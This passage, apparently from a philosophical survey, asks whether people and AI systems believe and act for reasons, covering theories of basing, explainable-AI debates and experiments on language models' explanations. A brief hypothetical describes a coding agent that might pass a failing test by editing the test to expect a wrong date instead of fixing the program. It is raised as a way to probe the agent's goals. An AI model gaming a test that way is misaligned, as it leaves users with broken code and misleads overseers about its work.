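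Fogal replies that this depends on what "regard" means. If it means only that a consideration plays a certain part in the agent's deliberation or motivation, everyone can accept the requirement. If it means that she believes the consideration counts in favour of the action, the requirement seems to exclude small children and intelligent animals. It also excludes a sceptic who thinks that nothing ever counts in favour of anything. The sceptic would presumably still go indoors when a storm came, and the storm would be her reason. Davidson describes a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, who might finally give in without believing, even at that moment, that it was worth doing.

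Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, suggests that the two sides may be describing different kinds of action. In one example, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for, but not why it should console him, which is perhaps because her lips are soft or because a kiss shows solidarity. Once she works this out, she carries on kissing him, now aware of her reason. Butterfill says the first kiss happens because it is in fact reasonable, and the later ones happen partly because Ayesha *finds* them reasonable.

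If an agent can be unaware of her reason, something other than her awareness must determine what it is. In Butterfill's example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She adores lilies, but she also appreciates being given any flowers, and either fact would justify buying them. Some philosophers hold that Ashwin's reason depends on what he believes, and others that it depends on how such actions normally succeed. On one version of the second view, Sarah's love of lilies is his reason if buying lilies has cheered people up in the past because they liked lilies, and if that success explains why he buys them now. Butterfill thinks that each account fits some actions. The second is attractive for dogs and infants, which act for purposes but show no sign of reflecting on reasons.

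### One relation or two

So far action has raised much the same problems as belief, which is some evidence that basing is a single relation. Fogal defines motivating reasons for both, as considerations that make an action or attitude intelligible from the person's own point of view. Singh reports that epistemologists, too, tend to be causalists, and traces this to Davidson's influence. Davidson himself compares action with belief, saying that we have no more reason to expect people always to act on their reasons than to expect them always to draw the conclusions their beliefs entail. For example, a person may want something and know how to get it, but never connect the desire with the knowledge.

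A desire, however, can be a legitimate part of a reason for acting, but it is a poor basis for a belief. Barry's hope for an A would be an excellent reason to study, but it doesn't show that he will get one. Anscombe held that practical reasoning differs in kind from proof because it starts from something wanted. She compares a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him around the shop. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and intentions are like the shopper's.

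People can also do things for no particular reason, such as doodling on an envelope. It would be much stranger to believe for no particular reason that the Patriots will win twelve games.

The largest difference is that an action usually has more stages. Freitag suggests that a reason supports an action by supporting the intention behind it. An intention can exist without any action, as Davidson came to recognise. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never start. If he does start, he has to move his body and keep adjusting as the boards split and the nails bend. This takes skill as well as a reason, whereas forming a belief normally requires no such skill.

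Causal theorists can explain all this most simply by saying that one relation connects reasons with both beliefs and intentions, and that actions also require a link between the intention and the movement. The climber whose own wishes unnerve him never forms an intention. The climber who decides to let go, and then loses his grip in horror, has an intention based on his reasons, but it lacks the required link to his movement. Followers of Anscombe would reject this division because they don't think the intention is a separate thing that causes the movement. They can still agree that people believe and act for reasons, but their account of acting is harder to extend to belief, since a belief need not be a means to anything.

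### From smoke to the street

Both kinds of basing can occur in one short episode. Nadia is working on the fourth floor when she smells smoke. She concludes that there is a fire, decides to leave, walks down the stairs and reaches the street. Her belief is based on the smoke, and her leaving is based on that belief and her wish not to be burned.

Suppose instead that she smells the smoke but takes no notice of it. She believes there is a fire because her horoscope warned her of one, and she leaves because of that belief. Her action is based on her belief, but her belief isn't based on her evidence.

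Now suppose she does infer from the smoke that there is a fire, but assumes it is small and someone will put it out. She leaves because her train goes in ten minutes. This time her belief is based on her evidence, but her action isn't based on her belief. The same would be true if the thought of the fire made her faint and she fell through an open fire door.

Finally, suppose that she infers that there is a fire, goes downstairs to escape it, and finds the street door locked. Her plan has failed, but her belief is still based on the smoke and her action on her belief, as they were when she got out. If the smoke had come from burnt toast, her belief would be false, but it would still be based on what she smelled.

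The result of an action is a poor guide to its basis. In the original case, the horoscope case and the train case, someone watching from across the street would see the same thing, a woman walking out of a burning building. Only the locked door case would look like a failure, even though the basing there is sound. This also matters when researchers such as Chacón Sartori compare a language model's explanations with what it does. Knowing what Nadia would have done if there had been no smoke, or no train, would be more informative, but even that could mislead if she had two reasons and either would have been enough.

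### Knowing how and knowing that

Nadia also has to *use* what she believes. She might know that nobody should take the lift during a fire and press the button anyway. Gilbert Ryle thought philosophers had overlooked this kind of failure because they took intelligence to consist in knowing truths. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) describes a clever chess player who tells his stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays stupidly. He has learned *that* various things are so without learning *how* to play.

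Ryle's main argument is that a regress follows if an action is intelligent only when the agent first considers the right rule. People can also consider a rule intelligently or stupidly, since they have to pick the right one and see how it applies. To do this intelligently, they would first need to consider another rule, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle thinks Carroll's story of the tortoise makes the same point about inference. He writes of a pupil who gets stuck as the tortoise does: "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason." For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some facts to others.

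Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, notes that Stanley also accuses Ryle of attacking a straw man. Ryle's regress argument does work best against people who think that an intelligent act needs a separate act of considering a rule before it, and few philosophers now think this. A person might know a truth and apply it without stopping to consider it. She might then also be unable to put it into words, so both sides can allow for skill that its owner can't explain.

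A strong chess player moves her knight and, when asked why, says only that the move looked right. Anscombe says that when the honest answer is "I don't know why I did it", the action is voluntary but not intentional. That seems wrong here, because the player knows that she is moving her knight and that she is doing it to win. In Fogal's terms, she can give a teleological reason but not a factual one. If her opponent's exposed king in fact led her to make the move, we have to decide whether it was her reason for the move or only a cause of it.

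Ryle would look at how she plays. If she makes such moves when the king is exposed but not when it is safe, and changes her plan sensibly when a defender appears, then she is responding to the exposed king as a good player should, and it seems right to call it her reason. Wilt has no such sensitivity to how lettuce bears on football. Leite might still object that she hasn't committed herself to this reason. A coach who pointed it out would give her something new to say, but she would have played the same move without the coach. Her opponent, by contrast, might explain a bad move by quoting an excellent maxim that had no influence on it.

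## Whether an AI system can have reasons of its own

When a coach says that a player moved her knight because the king was exposed, the player can agree or disagree. People also explain chess programs' moves this way, but it is less clear what they mean. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies the distinction between merely explanatory and motivating reasons to robots. Oversleeping may explain why a man missed a lecture without being his reason for missing it, though it could be his reason for going to the doctor. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, which we can look for in its programming and surroundings. Sandis asks whether a robot can also act in light of something it takes to favour its action.

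Much of the debate concerns classifiers, not language models. A classifier sorts cases, for example loan applicants into good and bad risks, and outputs only a label or a score. It gives no reasons, so people who want them usually use a second program to analyse the first, an approach studied in the field of explainable AI. A language model writes sentences, many of which look like reasons. Some of the arguments on each side work for only one of the two kinds of system.

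### Explaining a machine's decision as we explain a person's

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) defends explaining classifiers in terms of beliefs and desires. An engineer could write out every calculation in a neural network, but nobody could follow them well enough to see why the network had refused a loan. Zerilli thinks people are as hard to inspect as the most opaque networks, yet we readily explain a lenient sentence by saying that the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him.

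Zerilli takes the method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls it the intentional stance. We predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Suppose a chess computer has 20 or 30 legal moves. If we assume it knows the rules and the position and wants to win, we can rank the moves from wisest to most foolish and expect it to choose one of the top four. According to Zerilli, an explanation of roughly this form is often all anyone needs to judge whether an automated decision was justified, provided it also tracks how the system behaves.

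The tracking condition excludes some bad explanations, such as a bank citing an applicant's debts to explain a refusal when its system would have refused her whatever she owed. But Dennett has applied the intentional stance to clams and thermostats, and few people think a thermostat has reasons. Zerilli's argument supports *talking* about a classifier's reasons when this helps us assess its decisions. It doesn't establish that anything in the classifier is related to its output in the way Anna's exam results are related to her belief.

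Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the person who has to answer for a machine's decision. Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager who uses a computer system that recommends applicants. He ranks April among the three best because she has relevant experience, great grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. A trustworthy organisation has certified the system, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden faults. April is a Black woman, and the system may be biased against Black women. Or it may have detected that people with exactly her qualifications soon leave for better jobs, in which case the facts that impressed Herbert count against hiring her.

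Without the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell which of these is true, so his choice will be arbitrary whether or not he follows the recommendation. If he follows a biased recommendation, he discriminates against April without being able to know it. Baum and colleagues hold that he is then not responsible for this discrimination, just as Davidson has no reason for alerting a prowler he doesn't know about. They conclude that a human overseer who lacks the system's reasons adds little when the two agree, and often can't decide responsibly when they disagree. Herbert could rely on the system's track record, but in hiring it is hard to find out who was right, and his own record may be just as good.

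This shows what Herbert needs, but perhaps no system can supply it. He might also manage with less. A list of the facts that raised or lowered April's score would help him whether or not we call them the system's reasons, and Baum and colleagues accept that other kinds of explanation could work if he interpreted them properly.

One proposal adapts the idea of a motivating reason to machines through a "functional picture", on which something can count in favour of an action in the agent's eyes without the agent being aware of it. A system's reasons are then the pieces of information that play "a certain role" in determining its output, and the system can have them without reasoning in any demanding sense.

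The answer now depends on what role the information must play. Suppose a fault makes the system rank people with long surnames lower, and this is why April missed the top three. The length of her surname helped determine the output, but it seems no more a reason than Wilt's lettuce was. Baum and colleagues could exclude it by requiring the system to treat the information as bearing on how good an applicant is. They would then have to explain what it means for a system to do that.

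In a later talk, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues go further and argue that a system's outputs can fittingly be explained by its own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the idea that people rely on these systems because the systems do their jobs well. One could develop this by arguing that a system that picks good employees from very varied applicants must be sensitive to whatever makes them good. Being sensitive to normative reasons is at least part of acting for them, but it can't be all of it, since a thermometer also works well for us and doesn't act for reasons.

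### An objection from both kinds of theory

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, answers Zerilli and Baum. He divides accounts of explanation by reasons into two families and argues that neither fits a black-box model, whose workings people can't follow. On causal and dispositional accounts, a reason explains a decision through the agent's states. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could ground the normative attitudes that go with motivating reasons. On interpretive accounts, a reason shows why the decision seemed good from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must then be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought the reason mattered, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs.

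The second half of the argument is strong against classifiers. If someone asks Herbert why he cares about experience, he can say that the new manager will have to run a difficult team. If someone asks why the system gave weight to experience, the best available answer may be that experience was correlated with success in its training data. That explains the weight but doesn't identify anything the system took to count in favor of experience.

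The first half is more open to dispute because it assumes that a motivating reason comes with a normative attitude, which neither McCain's theory nor Turri's requires. Anyone who thinks a toddler can believe that her father is home because she hears the door, without judging that the sound is good evidence, can't dismiss a classifier merely because it makes no such judgement. Graff can reply that if we take away both the judgement and the agent's point of view, we are left with a merely explanatory reason, like Jessie's brain lesion. That seems right about the functional picture as it stands, but less clearly right about Turri's habits of thought, which were meant to distinguish reasons from lesions without adding a judgement.

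Graff also warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely too much on these systems, and prefers to call the explanations causal. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, instead recommends that the field shift its attention from causes to reasons.

A separate difficulty is that the usual tools for explaining a classifier may not find its reasons even if it has some. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu 2026) describes a popular one, LIME. If a complex model refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a much simpler model that gives the same verdict on Steve and takes an explanation from it, perhaps that he would have got the loan if his income had been higher. It would build a different simple model for another applicant, Stacey, because a simple model may match the complex one only for similar cases, as a straight line can lie close to a curve at one point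 but not everywhere. Babic and colleagues conclude that such tools are meant to reveal motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most.

Babic and colleagues think we can often do without motivating reasons. An American appeals court checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. In the same way, they say, people can trust a reliable system if they can justify the benefits and harms of using it. April might not be satisfied, because a good case for rejecting her doesn't show that her race played no part, which is again the difference between Anna and Barry.

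Their criticism applies to tools that imitate a model from outside. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method that works from inside the network, assigning each artificial neuron a "reason vector". The paper reports that changing a neuron in line with its vector changes the output as expected. A method like this can identify what causes a network's output, but it leaves open Graff's question of whether the network treats that cause as a reason.

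### Reasons that bind the one who gives them

Uwe Peters raises a different objection in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. He argues that giving reasons for a decision often prompts people to regulate themselves so that what they say comes true. If Herbert tells his colleagues that he turned someone down for lack of experience, he has some incentive to judge the next applicant by the same standard. His report can therefore be a good guide to what he does next even if it was inaccurate when he gave it. Peters says that AI explanation systems lack this self-regulation, so we shouldn't treat human and machine decisions as equally opaque.

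He is surely right about a classifier with a separate program to explain it, because nothing the second program produces reaches the first. But a language model's explanation stays in the text that the network takes as input, so it can affect what the model writes later in the same conversation. The effect ends with the conversation unless the software saves the text or the developers train on it. Researchers can test whether a model's later answers conform to its earlier explanations.

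The argument does not affect some uses of explanation. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, holds that explainable AI can supply public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs, and that some uncertainty about them is no worse than the uncertainty in any science that generalises from samples. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is less hopeful, pointing out that the moral case for a right to explanation often requires information about reasons, which may be impossible to get from automated systems.

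Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that using language at all requires being bound by reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to it, and to have to answer for it if someone challenges it or shows that it conflicts with something else one has said. Speakers keep track of what they and others are committed and entitled to. Sambrotta calls this practice the space of reasons and argues that language models are outside it. On this view, models conform to patterns that look like rules but don't follow the rules, because nothing they write obligates them.

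Sambrotta supports this by comparing how children and models learn. Adults who correct a child treat her as having said something that she must defend or take back, whereas developers who train a model on human ratings only adjust its statistics. A chatbot may give reasons, answer objections and withdraw its statements, but Sambrotta considers these simulations of assertion.

The trouble is that Sambrotta also denies that any behaviour could show otherwise. Marchettoni's *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (2025) starts from the same account of Brandom's, on which giving and asking for reasons is a kind of game, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that any AI system able to play the game belongs in the space of reasons. Sambrotta and Marchettoni disagree about whether a place in the game depends on how one plays or on a standing that playing alone can't earn.

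*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes the more specific objection that people assess a model's outputs and compare them with one another, but the model itself keeps no score. This version is easier to investigate. If a model says that a function returns local time and the user later shows that it returns something else, one can check whether the model also withdraws its other claims that relied on that assumption. This kind of test is a sensible way to look for commitment. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies Brandom's standard to one short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, but a single answer can't settle much.

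Even if models make no commitments, that doesn't show they have no reasons. The toddler who hears the door can't be held to account in Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons either. Anyone who thinks the toddler still believes something for a reason needs a further argument to deny that a model can.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that only an agent that can own its actions as commitments is morally responsible for them, and that owning them requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks that a language model's sentences are like the reading. Picking the next token at random from the likely ones varies the output without anybody choosing anything. A reasoning model that produces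 several solutions and keeps the most common one doesn't recognise any of them as supported by better reasons.

Models often pick tokens with some randomness, but this doesn't help to decide whether they have reasons, because developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token. That depends on why one token was more likely than another, and the log, question or premise that the model has just read may be part of the explanation.

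Keshet also relies on a description of training in which a model learns only to predict the next token of human text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from this kind of training that predicting tokens is *all* a model does. The goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system can do, and developers usually train the model further for other purposes. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe how developers train reasoning models. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks whether the steps or the final answer are correct, and training strengthens what succeeded. Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training is therefore false for these models. This removes one argument that a model's thoughts can't mean anything to it, but doesn't prove that they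 do.

Basing may not require ownership. The man who is fighting his prejudice against beards disowns the inference that someone with a beard is a liar, but on Turri's theory the beard is still his reason for believing it. If that theory is right, a language model could write things for reasons even if Keshet is correct that nobody should blame it.

### Whether there are beliefs to base anything on

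A belief or an action has to exist before it can have a basis. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives what it calls the easiest argument that language models have beliefs, which is that many of them know that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. Almost every philosopher accepts the second step, but the first is doubtful, since we also say that a phone knows where we are.

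In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident that the models have such internal states. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a view of the board. It mostly produced legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time.

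A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but researchers have to intervene on those activations to find out whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects. A causal theorist of basing would ask for this kind of evidence, because it supports the claim that such a state affects the output and that its content explains what effect it has.

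Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence about whether chatbots have dispositions to act is inconclusive. They ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. A chatbot's behaviour in games suggests rich plans of action, but they don't find this decisive. They treat this mainly as a question about the chatbot, which developers build on top of a language model, and treat representation mainly as a question about the model itself.

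Whether a system has goals matters more for action than for belief. Davidson's reasons for action include a desire or some other pro attitude, so a system without goals can't act for reasons of his kind. But much of the basing relation could still hold between a system's states even if we didn't call them beliefs. Suppose that Othello-GPT represents a square as occupied and for that reason gives a low probability to a move there. The first state leads to the second in a way that fits what both are about. A philosopher who reserves "belief" for creatures with goals could still ask whether the first state causes the second in the right way, which theories of basing try to answer.

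Kempt and Lavie take a middle position. They say that models reason by imitating people who think out loud, and that this simulated reasoning is a limited form of real reasoning, although models don't have mental states in the demanding sense philosophers use. This fits awkwardly with the usual view of inference, on which a person who infers something comes to *believe* it on the basis of her premises. Kempt and Lavie need either a less demanding notion of belief, which Goldstein and Levinstein's representations might satisfy, or an account of reasoning that doesn't involve basing.

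### When responding to reasons is enough

Some philosophers would look at how a system responds to reasons and set its inner states aside. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes its standard from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on human responsibility. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. The paper holds that weak responsiveness is enough for agency and that current language models arguably have some.

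How demanding the standard is depends largely on what "recognise" means. If it means only that the output changes when the reason changes, the standard is very low. The version of Wilt whose belief about lettuce sustains his forecast would meet it, since he would give up the forecast if the lettuce turned out to be fresh, yet he has no reason for the forecast at all. A better standard would require the response to fit the reason over a wide range of cases, changing when, and only when, something relevant changes.

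Experiments can test this. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports giving language models questions along with different kinds of evidence. The models showed high confidence and accuracy when the evidence was true and relevant. Conflicting evidence produced inconsistent responses, and irrelevant evidence lowered both confidence and accuracy. A good reasoner wouldn't become less sure of an answer after reading something irrelevant to it. The models tested are now old, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how current systems behave. The results also don't show that the models had no reasons, because people respond badly to evidence too.

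Ned Block's imaginary machine, Blockhead, would pass every such test. It holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a gigantic table of all possible exchanges. It would respond to every relevant change as a reasonable person would, but only because the right reply was already in the table. If Blockhead has no reasons, then no pattern of responses is enough for having them, and how a system produces its responses also matters. Millière and Buckner point out that language models aren't Blockheads, since they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only so much. But they may still rely on shallow shortcuts that work in familiar cases and fail when someone rewords the task. Telling whether a model is responding to a reason therefore takes evidence both from varied tests and from inside the model.

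### A coding agent and a failing test

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Suppose a user asks one to fix a program that fails a test. The agent runs the test and reads the log, which shows that the program dated an order 4 March when it was placed in New York late on 3 March. The agent writes that the program parses the date in the wrong time zone, and it edits the line that does the parsing.

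The mistake in that line might be so common in published code that the agent would have corrected it whatever the log contained. The agent would then resemble Barry, who has good evidence for his belief but holds it because of something else, even though the edit may look like an obvious response to evidence.

A *causal* theorist could begin by replacing the log with one of the same length about a missing file, to see whether the agent still edits the date. If it does, she should check for a second sufficient cause, as with Sally, who had both a good reason and a wish. To do so, she could rewrite the faulty line so that it no longer looks like the common mistake, then change the log again. If the edit now depends on the log, the log was a cause after all.

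She keeps the length the same to rule out a deviant causal chain. A network can take in only a limited amount of text, so a very long log might leave no room for the rest of the program, and the agent might edit the date line because no other line was left. The log would then have caused the edit much as seeing Sylvia caused Plantinga to believe that his leg hurt.

McCain takes reasons to be states of the thinker, so applying his definition also requires finding activations that represent the wrong date and showing that changing them changes the edit while the log stays the same. If the log affects the edit only through the written diagnosis, then by his definition the edit is based on the diagnosis and the diagnosis on the log, but the edit isn't based on the log. It is based on the log only in a wider sense that allows a chain of bases. However, the log is still part of the network's input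 when the agent makes the edit, so it may also affect the edit directly.

Because the edit is an action, Davidson would also require a goal. The agent might be trying to repair the program or only to make the test pass. If passing the test were its only goal, it could just as well have changed the test to expect 4 March. We could get evidence of which goal it has, if it has one, by seeing what it does when changing the test is easier than repairing the program.

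For a *judgement* theorist, the log must lead to the edit because the agent takes the log to support it. The agent's sentence about the time zone isn't enough to show this, since the agent might write it without its affecting the edit. A better experiment would keep the log unchanged and add a note that the test machine's clock runs a day fast, so that the log is no longer good evidence of a fault in the program. If the agent then doesn't make the edit, it is responding to what the log is evidence *for*, as So-Hyun should when the statistician tells her that her evidence doesn't support her conclusion. Ye would still want to know that the log leads to the edit because of a state that represents the log as supporting it. Smithies could answer that the agent merely has a more complicated disposition.

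Leite would ask whether the agent stands by its reason. If the user points out that the log came from an older version of the program, the agent should withdraw the edit or find other grounds for it. Unlike a dog, a coding agent can state its reason, defend it and take it back. So Leite's theory, which seems too demanding for animals, may be easier for a language model to satisfy, unless Leite also requires the agent to be able to bear the responsibility, as Keshet would insist.

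On a *competence* theory, one edit isn't enough evidence. Turri would need to know whether the agent has a standing habit of going from failure logs to the faults they indicate. Researchers could test this by giving it a hundred other failures in programs it has never seen. If it usually finds the fault, it has the habit, since its weights don't change from one task to the next. They would still need to show that this edit came from the habit and not from a memorised correction. A good coding agent could probably satisfy Turri's theory more easily than the others, if he allows that a machine's habits can be *cognitive* traits.

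Titus and Carter require the agent to use what it read in aiming to know what is wrong, so they would look at what it does next. Moving every time back five hours would make the test pass, since New York is five hours behind Greenwich time on 3 March, but it would give some wrong dates in summer, when the difference is only four hours. An agent with proper respect for what it takes to know would rerun the test and try a date in July. Titus and Carter could object that a widget might do this too. They would then have to say what Simone Biles has, when she corrects herself on the beam, that the agent lacks, and how anyone watching her could tell.

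## Coherence, grounding and basing as tests of an AI system's explanations

Coherence is the easiest of the three tests to apply to an AI system's explanation because it requires only the text, but it is not a good test.

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs, and that no belief has to serve as a foundation. Laurence BonJour defended the best-known modern version in 1985, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists his criteria for a coherent system. The beliefs must be logically consistent, and they should not make one another improbable. The system is more coherent if many strong inferences connect its beliefs, and less coherent if it splits into unrelated groups or leaves anomalies unexplained. An explanation that merely avoids contradicting itself isn't very coherent by these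 criteria.

An old objection is that a set of beliefs could meet all the criteria for coherence and have no connection to the world. Other, equally coherent sets of beliefs will also contradict it. Suppose a program runs faster after an engineer changes it. One colleague says that the processor now spends less time waiting for data, and another says that it now carries out more instructions at once. Each could give a coherent defence of their explanation, and only a measurement could show who was right.

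Coherentists often reply with an example about witnesses. If several people independently tell the same unlikely story, it may well be true, even if none of them is very reliable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that John committed a robbery, and that each of two witnesses would accuse him 60% of the time if he did it and 20% of the time if he didn't. One accusation raises the probability that he is guilty to 25%, and two independent accusations raise it to 50%.

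BonJour thought that agreement could have this effect even if no witness had any credibility alone. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that it can't, given the usual definitions. If one witness's report doesn't change the probability that John is guilty, that witness must be equally likely to accuse him whether he is guilty or innocent. If the witnesses are also independent, the probability that both accuse him is the product of their separate probabilities, which is also the same whether he is guilty or innocent. Their agreement is therefore no evidence of his guilt. Some philosophers dispute Olsson's definitions, but BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism.

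Coherence is weaker evidence of truth in a language model's explanation than in the reports of independent witnesses. One model writes all the steps, using the earlier ones as input to the later ones, so their agreement is more like the consistency of a single witness's long story. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training on human text and human ratings makes models good at writing explanations that seem logical to people. That is a reason to expect a model's explanations to be coherent whether or not they are true.

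### Clues and crossing entries

BonJour tried to give experience a role by adding the Observation Requirement. A system of beliefs must attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of beliefs that arise without inference, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. Haack (1992), in *Coherentism Discomposed*, finds this requirement ambiguous. It may mean only that a person must *believe* that she has such beliefs and that they are reliable. That is compatible with coherentism, but it doesn't guarantee that she has observed anything. Or it may mean that she must actually have such beliefs. Then experience does play a role in justification, but justification no longer depends only on how her beliefs relate to each other, so the theory is no longer coherentist.

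The same ambiguity affects explanations that language models write. If an agent's explanation cites a measurement, the agent may have taken that measurement or only written that it did, and the explanation could use the same words in either case.

Susan Haack's theory, foundherentism, compares a person's beliefs to the answers in a crossword. An answer should fit both its clue, which corresponds to experience, and the answers that cross it, which correspond to other beliefs. As the University of Southampton's *Justification* points out, filling the grid with just any words that fit doesn't solve the crossword. For an agent trying to speed up a program, the measurements are the clues, so its claims about the program should fit the measurements as well as each other.

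Both BonJour and Haack also require something like basing. According to Haack, BonJour holds that a justifying inference must be a person's actual reason for continuing to hold the belief, not just one available to her. Haack counts experiences and beliefs as a person's evidence only if they belong to the "causal nexus" of the belief, a condition quoted in the University of Colorado's *Susan Haack's Foundherentist Theory of Empirical Justification*. On either theory, Barry's exam results don't justify his belief that he will get an A, however well they fit with it.

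### Making a model's answers consistent

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) built REFLEX around a language model of the time, in an early attempt to make such a model's beliefs consistent. They counted the model as believing a statement if it answered "yes" when asked whether the statement was true. By this standard, it believed that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, and it was more confident about spiders.

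REFLEX prompts the model for reasons why each possible answer might be true, then checks whether the model believes those reasons, then prompts it for reasons for those reasons, and so on. For the giraffe, the model's reasons were that giraffes are mammals and that mammals give live birth. REFLEX connects all these statements in a graph, which contains more than 350 statements for an average question. A separate program then removes the contradictions by switching some statements between true and false. It looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty, where changing a more confident belief carries a larger penalty. In the example, it marked the claim about spiders false and chose the giraffe.

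Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points on three sets of questions, and overall accuracy did not fall. This is roughly what one would expect from the old objection to coherentism. The software has only the model's own statements to use, so if most of them had supported the claim about the spider, it could have made them consistent by rejecting the claim about the giraffe.

REFLEX does better on basing than on grounding. The software uses the graph to pick the final answer, so the graph is part of what produces the whole system's answer. But the reasons in the graph may not have led the original model to say that giraffes give live birth, since the model answered that question before REFLEX prompted it for reasons.

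### Tuning a compiler and tuning a network

Chacón Sartori wanted to know whether coherent explanations, correct explanations and successful actions go together. He gave a language model two engineering jobs that differ in how much the model can observe of what matters. He defines the "observability gap" as

Gap(C, O) = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

where C stands for the factors that really determine what happens and O for what the agent can observe. H(C), the entropy of the causes, is the amount of uncertainty about them before anyone looks. I(O; C), the mutual information, is the amount of that uncertainty that the observations remove. If a program may be slow for any of four equally likely reasons, the uncertainty is two bits. A measurement that narrows them down to two equally likely reasons removes one bit, so the gap is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. A gap of 0 means that the observations settle what the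 causes are, and a gap of 1 means that they are no help.

Chacón Sartori doesn't calculate the gap for either job. He ranks the jobs by describing what the model could see, which is reasonable, but his results don't depend on the formula.

Both jobs used the same loop. The model read some measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change, and received feedback on the result. It repeated this loop ten times, writing its reasoning in a fixed format each time.

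In the job with low observability, the model tuned a compiler, which is software that translates a program into instructions for a processor. It worked on ten small benchmark programs and could choose among 12 changes, such as vectorisation, which makes a program process several numbers at once. The model saw a few summary figures, including how often the processor failed to find data in its cache, a fast nearby memory, but it couldn't see most of what went on inside the processor.

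In the job with high observability, the model tuned the training of a small neural network that recognises images. The model could choose from 24 changes, such as lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It could see the network's errors directly, and also the size of the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights.

An action counted as a success if it improved the outcome, and an explanation counted as grounded if the hypothesis matched the measured changes. In compiler tuning, 72% of actions succeeded but only 41% of explanations were grounded. In network tuning, 60% of actions succeeded and 90% of explanations were grounded. The success rate minus the explanation rate was +31 points for the compiler and −30 for the network, a difference of 61 points (95% confidence interval 33 to 91). The tests mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, with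 GPT-5.2 as a check. Newer models have superseded both, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the argument based on them could be applied to any model.

One benchmark program, jacobi-2d, illustrates the first result. The model proposed vectorisation to reduce cache misses. The program ran at most 1.27% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. Chacón Sartori thinks the improvement probably came from something the model had no access to, such as how the processor fetches data in advance.

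In the third round of work on the network, he reports, the model correctly diagnosed that its switch to a simpler training method, stochastic gradient descent, had made training unstable, since the gradients had shot up. It responded by turning on gradient clipping, which caps their size. The network's error on images held back from training then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori suggests that when measurements are uninformative, the model relies on rules of thumb from its training text, such as that nested loops with small bodies benefit from unrolling. These rules are good enough for choosing actions but not for explaining why the actions work. When measurements are informative, the model can diagnose the problem from them but has less reliable rules for choosing a remedy. He predicts that jobs with intermediate observability, such as tuning database queries, will show gaps between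 +31 and −30. He acknowledges that the two jobs differ in other ways, including the number of possible changes and the complexity of their effects, so he doesn't claim that observability causes the reversal.

### Five profiles

From these results Chacón Sartori draws a standard that he calls integrated justification, which a system meets when it satisfies all three of his conditions. He also uses the conditions to sort agents into five profiles:

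| Profile | Coherent | Grounded | Based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
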